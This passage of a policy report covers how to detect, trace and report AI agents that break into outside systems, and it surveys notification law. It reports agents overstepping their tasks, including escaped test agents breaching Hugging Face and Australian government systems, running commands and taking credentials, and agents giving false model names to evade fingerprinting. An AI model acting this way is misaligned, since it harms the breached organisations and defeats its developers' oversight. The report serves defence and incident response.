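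The trials also produced a false alarm. A legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the page anyway, used the planted key instead and lost its access. As companies use more agents, an attempt to use a planted key will become weaker evidence of an intruder. Ghifiardi therefore favors a temporary, limited response, such as the 15-minute suspension in these trials.

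A planted key might well have caught OpenAI's agents in July. If one of the 14 exposed credentials they tested had been fake, it could have raised an alert about 19 hours before the first internal data left Hugging Face's servers. But other automated programs also try publicly exposed keys, so staff might have dismissed the alert. A planted key on an internal server would have given a later but much stronger warning.

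An alert from a planted key shows the address from which the key was used, which may be only a relay. The key can help trace the agent further because it is a unique string that a model provider can search for. The search has to allow for agent software that hides secrets from the model. Pasquini and colleagues found that Hermes Agent, a popular program, shows the model only the first six and last four characters of some keys.

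### Recognizing the model

A model tends to repeat certain phrases, pause for typical lengths of time and react to errors in similar ways. Fingerprinting means comparing these patterns in an intruding agent's behavior with samples from known models. The victim can do this without the operator's help but needs recent samples from every model it wants to recognize.

The decoys that Pasquini and colleagues built request the model's name as well as a change record, but the names are often false. Thirteen of the 15 models tested sometimes named the same retired Claude model, so an investigator who believed this answer could have blamed Anthropic for another company's model. The first name offered was correct in 76 percent of runs. Ignoring common false names raised accuracy to 89 percent. The researchers compared writing styles when no usable name remained.

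Other researchers have used different evidence. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded agents' clicks, scrolling and timing on websites. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents specially designed tasks and recorded every step. Missed and mistaken identifications both lower the F1 scores in the table, which run from 0 to 100.

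| Experiment | Models | Result under familiar conditions | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, names and style | 15 | 91–92% correct | 90–92% with unfamiliar agent software |
| Pasquini and colleagues, style alone | 15 | 45–54% correct | 41–51% with unfamiliar agent software |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 | F1 of 73–79 | F1 of 10–21 with unfamiliar agent software, in a test of six models |
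| Wang and colleagues | 24 | 91–99% correct | About 80% when some models are not in the reference set |

The best results depend on conditions that a victim rarely has. Wang and colleagues could choose the agent's tasks, which a victim can't. In a test of six models by Lugoloobi and colleagues, changing the agent software made their method no better than guessing, which would have scored about 17. Training the method on both programs brought the score back to between 74 and 81. The method also needs many recorded events. Its average F1 score was 27 after ten events and 72 after 100, so an agent that reads a few files and leaves would be hard to recognize.

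An operator can try to disguise the model. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92 percent of runs. Writing style still identified the right model in 77 percent of those runs, in a test of six models on one task. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays made their method much less accurate until they retrained it on delayed sessions.

Investigators can use a correct fingerprint to decide which developer to ask first, but it doesn't identify the operator, because many customers use the same model. If the model is Claude, for instance, Anthropic may be able to search its logs for a marker and find the account. If anyone can download the model, its developer may have no relevant records.

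A model that only its developer uses would be an exception, because recognizing it would also identify the source organization. Most of the July agents ran on such a model, but outsiders had no samples from it for comparison, so a fingerprinting program would at best have reported an unknown model.

### Watermarks in an agent's choices

A watermark is a pattern that somebody adds so that others can recognize it later. Text watermarks steer a model toward certain words according to a secret key. Paraphrasing can remove them, and a victim mostly sees an agent's commands rather than its prose. *AgentMark* (2026) therefore puts the watermark in the agent's choice of actions.

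Suppose an agent would search a website 60 percent of the time and open a menu the other 40 percent. Its software normally uses a random number to make the choice. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key instead. The agent still searches about 60 percent of the time, but someone with the key can check whether a long series of choices fits the computed numbers.

The pattern can also encode a number that identifies the agent's owner, which a fingerprint can't do. Telling a million owners apart takes 20 bits, or 20 yes-or-no answers. A choice between two options with 60/40 odds can carry at most 0.97 bits, so the agent has to make at least 21 such choices. If one option has a 99 percent chance at each choice, a choice carries only 0.08 bits and the agent needs about 250 of them.

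The owner has to install the watermark, so it won't help against criminals. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which checking the mark also requires the secret key and the owner's log of the probabilities at each step. Anyone with the key could forge the evidence. An owner that cooperates this closely could instead search its ordinary logs for the victim's request, so action watermarks seem to add little to tracing.

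### Checking who the customers are

Cloud and model providers can verify a customer's identity when the account opens and keep records of its use. Once investigators have found the account, they can identify the operator sooner, though these measures don't help them find it.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers, storage and networks to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those whose transactions could result in the training of certain large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The AGORA policy database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule might not cover a company that sells only access to a model, and it would not cover a criminal with a genuine American identity.

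The European Union's AI Act deals with records instead of customers' identities. According to Zhao, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. The duty applies from December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. Article 12 would probably not have covered the agents in the known incidents, because most were doing research or taking internal tests.

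Identity checks also burden many innocent customers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects foreign customers to face more questions about their ownership and use of cloud services. Providers would have to store the answers, which thieves could steal. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick call the proposed duties potentially burdensome and compare them to those of the financial industry. They also note that the broad definition of covered services includes proxy services. Including these could help with tracing, because intruders use them as relays.

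If a provider had a million customers and 832 malicious accounts, the number in Anthropic's analysis, it would have to check about 1,200 people for each malicious account. Some malicious accounts would pass anyway, because criminals also use keys stolen from genuine customers. Checking only customers who want large amounts of computing or access to hacking tools would be cheaper and less intrusive, though a criminal could stay below the threshold.

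### Which method helps in which case

| Method | Interval it could shorten | Agent that oversteps its task | Escaped test agent | Criminal using a hosted model | Criminal using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source organization's provenance records | Dwell, tracing and notification time | Yes | Yes, if the log covers the escape route | No, unless the provider keeps them | No |
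| Provider's search for a marker | Tracing time | Yes | Yes | Yes, but possibly with many false matches | Only if a service hosts the model and keeps the text |
| Planted credentials | Dwell time | Only if the agent looks for keys | Only if the agent looks for keys | Yes | Yes |
| Fingerprinting | Tracing time | Suggests which developer to ask | Little help with an unreleased model | Suggests which developer to ask | Identifies a model that anyone can download |
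| Action watermarks | Tracing time | Only if the owner adds them | Only if the owner adds them | No | No |
| Customer checks | Time from finding an account to naming its operator | Rarely needed | Not needed | Yes, unless the account is stolen | Only for rented servers |

In the Medicare case, only OpenAI's own records could have helped much, because Services Australia had noticed nothing that would prompt it to ask. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' outgoing connections daily, it could have spotted the connection to an Australian government portal the next morning instead of 54 days later. It could then have immediately sent Services Australia the address and time from the log.

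Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines are the hardest to trace. A planted key can expose the intrusion within minutes, but investigators still have to follow the connection back through each intermediary.

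## Notification duties and contact channels

When a source organization finds a break-in in its own agents' transcripts, it usually learns who the victim is and when the agent got in, but the victim learns nothing until somebody tells it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026 that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

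How the source organization classifies an event can affect whether it notifies the victim. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it had long treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and worked with the victim immediately, but it handled the wiki activity as another example of misalignment. Security teams have a routine for contacting the owner of an affected system, but researchers studying odd model behavior may not.

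### Who has to report, and to whom

AI laws put the duty to report on the developer, while cybersecurity and privacy laws mostly put it on the organization whose systems or data an intruder reached.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
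| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | The same authorities | Learning that the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's frontier-AI law | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
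| New York's frontier-AI law, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | The national response team or authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, one more month for a final report |
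| US critical-infrastructure reporting act | Organizations that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, designates by rule | CISA | Reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 72 hours, once CISA's rule takes effect |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organization holding the personal information | The privacy regulator and the people affected | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach occurred | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |

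Press accounts differ on the EU deadlines. Nolan attributes limits of 15 days and two days to Article 55, while The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* attributes limits of five and 15 days to the code. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines come from the code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a developer could argue that it owed no report. That argument is weaker once the agent is on the open internet, and OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about the wiki.

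None of these rules requires the source organization to tell the victim. Developers report to a regulator, and Article 55 does not oblige the AI Office to pass the report on. The cybersecurity and privacy laws don't help a victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion, because its own reporting deadline hasn't started to run. The EU's data-protection law comes closer, since a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. But that duty depends on a business relationship, which the source organization usually doesn't have with the victim.

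Notification deadlines that start when a developer learns of an intrusion also give developers a reason not to look for one, because a developer that never rereads its transcripts never has anything to report. In the Medicare case, a duty to tell the victim within 72 hours would have brought OpenAI's email forward by 26 days, from 10 September to 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had a record of the break-in.

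### Break-ins that take no personal data

Privacy laws apply only if an intruder reaches personal information, and agents looking for statistics or test answers often don't seek any. The activity that OpenAI found on four Australian bodies' systems shows how hard it is to set any other threshold for notification. The table summarises OpenAI's account, as reported by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

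| Body | How the agents got in | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Found a way to gain non-public access, and ran commands | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Sent requests with credentials that the public website supplies to every browser | Settings, job logs and website metadata |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
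| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Used outside browsing and download services, after failing to bypass access controls | Statistics that appear to have been public |

OpenAI found no access to individual health or crime records in any of the four cases. Australia's breach-notification rules depend on the type of data taken, so they probably would not have applied even to the Medicare portal, where the agent could run commands on a government server. Yet that ability is the best reason to notify the victim, because another intruder could use the same flaw to do far more damage.

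NIS2 covers incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, whether or not they involve personal data. An intrusion by an agent that can run commands on a hospital's server might qualify, but one by an agent that reads a price list probably wouldn't. For cloud companies and some other digital providers, the EU's detailed criteria include unauthorized access that is "suspectedly malicious" and could cause severe disruption. A victim that finds an unknown intruder would suspect malice, but if the developer has already explained that its agent was looking for skin-medicine statistics, the victim may conclude that this criterion doesn't apply.

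California's threshold is much higher. Most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these. Regulators can still investigate afterward, and The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack.

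Of the deadlines in the EU code, the five-day one best fits a break-in, although the developer still has to decide whether the breach was serious. As The Next Web points out, the German wiki case fits none of the code's categories well.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI acknowledged in a statement on 5 September 2026 that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation and use. It promised a framework within weeks. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had already signed such a standard, the EU code, but accepts that the code doesn't cover misalignment that involves no security breach or measurable harm.

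OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared 11 days later, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties generally follow a slower timeline. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details.

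These deadlines are for telling the public and don't commit OpenAI to telling a victim by any particular date. A break-in at another organization is the kind of case most likely to go on the slow track. Delaying publication makes sense because a public report can expose a flaw before the victim has repaired it, but that reason doesn't apply to a private message to the victim. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't set a deadline for telling victims either. It commits the company to meeting legal deadlines for reports to authorities and to considering whether other "external outreach is advisable".

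OpenAI also has to decide which cases are serious enough to disclose. According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, OpenAI judged that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. The institute might reasonably want to know about a failed attempt, if only to check whether other attempts had succeeded.

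At the October hearing, Kwon went further than the framework, telling the committee it was better "to inform even with partial information". Anthropic has set no public deadline comparable to OpenAI's, though in July it notified the victims it could reach within three days. Both companies told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. Google appears to have made no public promise to notify victims. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said the company aimed to inform governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, a much higher threshold than a single break-in.

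Australia plans to replace such promises with a legal duty. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "agentic cyber incidents". The recommendations create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. Prime Minister Albanese also announced a regulator with the power to fine companies. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the planned standards would require companies to notify the government rapidly. In the Medicare case, that notification would have reached the victim's own government. If the victim were a private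 company, it would still depend on the regulator to pass the warning on.

### Contact channels

An organization can publish a security contact in a text file called security.txt at a standard location on its website. The file must include a contact method and an expiry date, so that a sender can tell whether the information is still current. Many small sites have no such file, in which case a sender can try the hosting company, which can forward the message.

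A published address may lead to a team that expects reports of software flaws rather than break-ins. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes how the company reports flaws it finds in other organizations' software. A security engineer reviews each report, which typically covers the flaw's impact, the affected versions and how to reproduce it. OpenAI then generally follows the recipient's disclosure procedure and promises no strict timeline for publication. The email to Services Australia followed much the same pattern. This works reasonably well for a flaw that nobody has used yet, but after a break-in the victim's incident responders also have to search its records and replace credentials.

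National response teams, often called CERTs or CSIRTs, can find the right person at an organization the sender doesn't know, and they are a fallback when nobody answers. OpenAI's policy lists CERTs and CISA as possible recipients, alongside or instead of the software's owner. If OpenAI had copied its September email to the Australian Signals Directorate, which takes cyber incident reports around the clock, the warning would have had a second route into the government. Kwon has since said that OpenAI should use all the right channels so that several parts of a government hear about an incident.

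Industry sharing groups help more when there are many possible victims. Banks, hospitals and other sectors have groups called ISACs, whose members exchange addresses, file hashes and other warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has an information-sharing agreement. A developer could ask the Forum's members whether they recognize an agent, or a victim could ask an ISAC whether others have had the same intruder. But a hobbyist's wiki or a small file host probably belongs to neither.

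Victims may need to contact developers too. Sparke Helmore advises organizations to notify an AI provider immediately and ask for more information if they suspect it has compromised their systems. OpenAI accepts outside reports of security incidents.

Governments also need a way to contact each other. In September 2026, as Axios reported, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, together with a dialogue on AI. Such a channel would be most useful if a company's agent in one country broke into a sensitive system in the other, where officials might mistake the accident for espionage or an attack. The United States and Russia agreed on a similar link for cyber incidents in 2013, and Washington used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel depends on developers finding and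 reporting such incidents.

### What a first message needs

The first message should give the victim enough detail to find the activity in its own records without writing back. The table shows what the research firm in the invented case could have sent to the freight company.

| Item | Example | What the victim can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact times, with time zone | 2 March 2026, 14:03:45 to 14:04:20 UTC | Find the log entries and preserve them |
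| System entered | The price database, by its network name | Alert the team that runs it |
| Source address | The server that the research firm rents | Search for other visits from the same address |
| Account and credential | The employee's username, and the published code that contained the password | Replace the password and remove it from the code |
| Data read, changed or left behind | 48,000 rows read, nothing changed | Judge the harm |
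| State of the agent | Stopped on 18 March | Decide how urgent containment is |
| What remains unchecked | The agent's activity before 2 March | Check those dates itself |
| Named contact | A person's name, phone number and case number | Ask questions without going through a general inbox |

The first line of the message should state that an agent entered the victim's system. Otherwise, staff may treat the message as a routine report of a flaw, as Services Australia seems to have done. The sender should also list anything the agent left behind. According to Information Age, the email to Services Australia mentioned a small test file that the model had created on the server. Without that detail, staff who found the file might have taken it for a sign of another intruder.

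The sender shouldn't put a working password in an email, since other people may be able to read it. A username or key identifier is usually enough for the owner to find the credential. The recipient also has to rule out a hoax, because attackers often use fake break-in notices to trick staff into opening malicious files. It can call a number on the sender's official website or compare the times in the message with its own logs. The sender should ask for a reply and try another channel if none arrives within a day. A phone call might have got OpenAI's email read sooner.

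### Fast notice or firm facts

Fast notice matters largely because only the victim can replace a stolen credential, close the flaw and preserve its logs, and all of these get harder or less useful with time. If Services Australia kept logs for 90 days, records of the 19 June break-in would have lasted until 17 September. A notice on 12 August would have left 36 days to preserve them, but only six would have remained when staff opened the email on 11 September. The logs would have been gone by 22 September, when the agency asked OpenAI for details.

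Developers have reasons to wait before notifying possible victims. An agent's transcript can be misleading, as Claude's was in the 2025 espionage campaign, and a developer may not know at first whether an address belongs to a real company or a mock target. Automated searches, such as Anthropic's, also produce far too many candidates to report them all. If a developer reported every doubtful match, recipients would soon ignore its messages.

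Supporters of fast notice can accept all of this and still object to a delay of weeks. Before giving notice, a developer needs to confirm only that its agent entered a real system and who owns that system. The agent's motives, the full list of files and the cause of the failure can follow. NIS2 requires reporting in stages, with a warning within 24 hours and a final report much later. The victims Anthropic contacted in July could check their systems before the company changed its view of its models' motives.

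Those who favor waiting reply that a mistaken early notice can do harm that a correction doesn't undo. A hospital might shut down a system unnecessarily, or leave a stolen password in place because the notice didn't mention it. The Medicare case shows that waiting doesn't remove this risk. In its email, sent 29 days after it had documented the break-in, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Staff who relied on the email could have left those credentials active. A message in August that said "we have not yet checked whether it took credentials" would have been less complete but safer.

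Lawyers may also advise a company not to put an admission in writing while authorities are considering whether it broke the law. Lawmakers can reduce this concern by protecting early reports. The US critical-infrastructure act, for example, keeps reports to CISA out of evidence in court. Extending this protection to notices sent directly to victims would encourage companies to notify them sooner, but it could make it harder for victims to recover their losses. One compromise would be to protect the notice while letting courts see the underlying logs.

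Delaying notification is easier to justify when the agent's operator is a criminal using a provider's service. If one victim shuts out the intruder, the criminal may realize that somebody is watching and move to accounts the provider hasn't found yet. The provider therefore has to weigh that victim's losses against those of later victims. A company whose own agent broke in doesn't face this choice, because it can stop the agent before notifying anyone.
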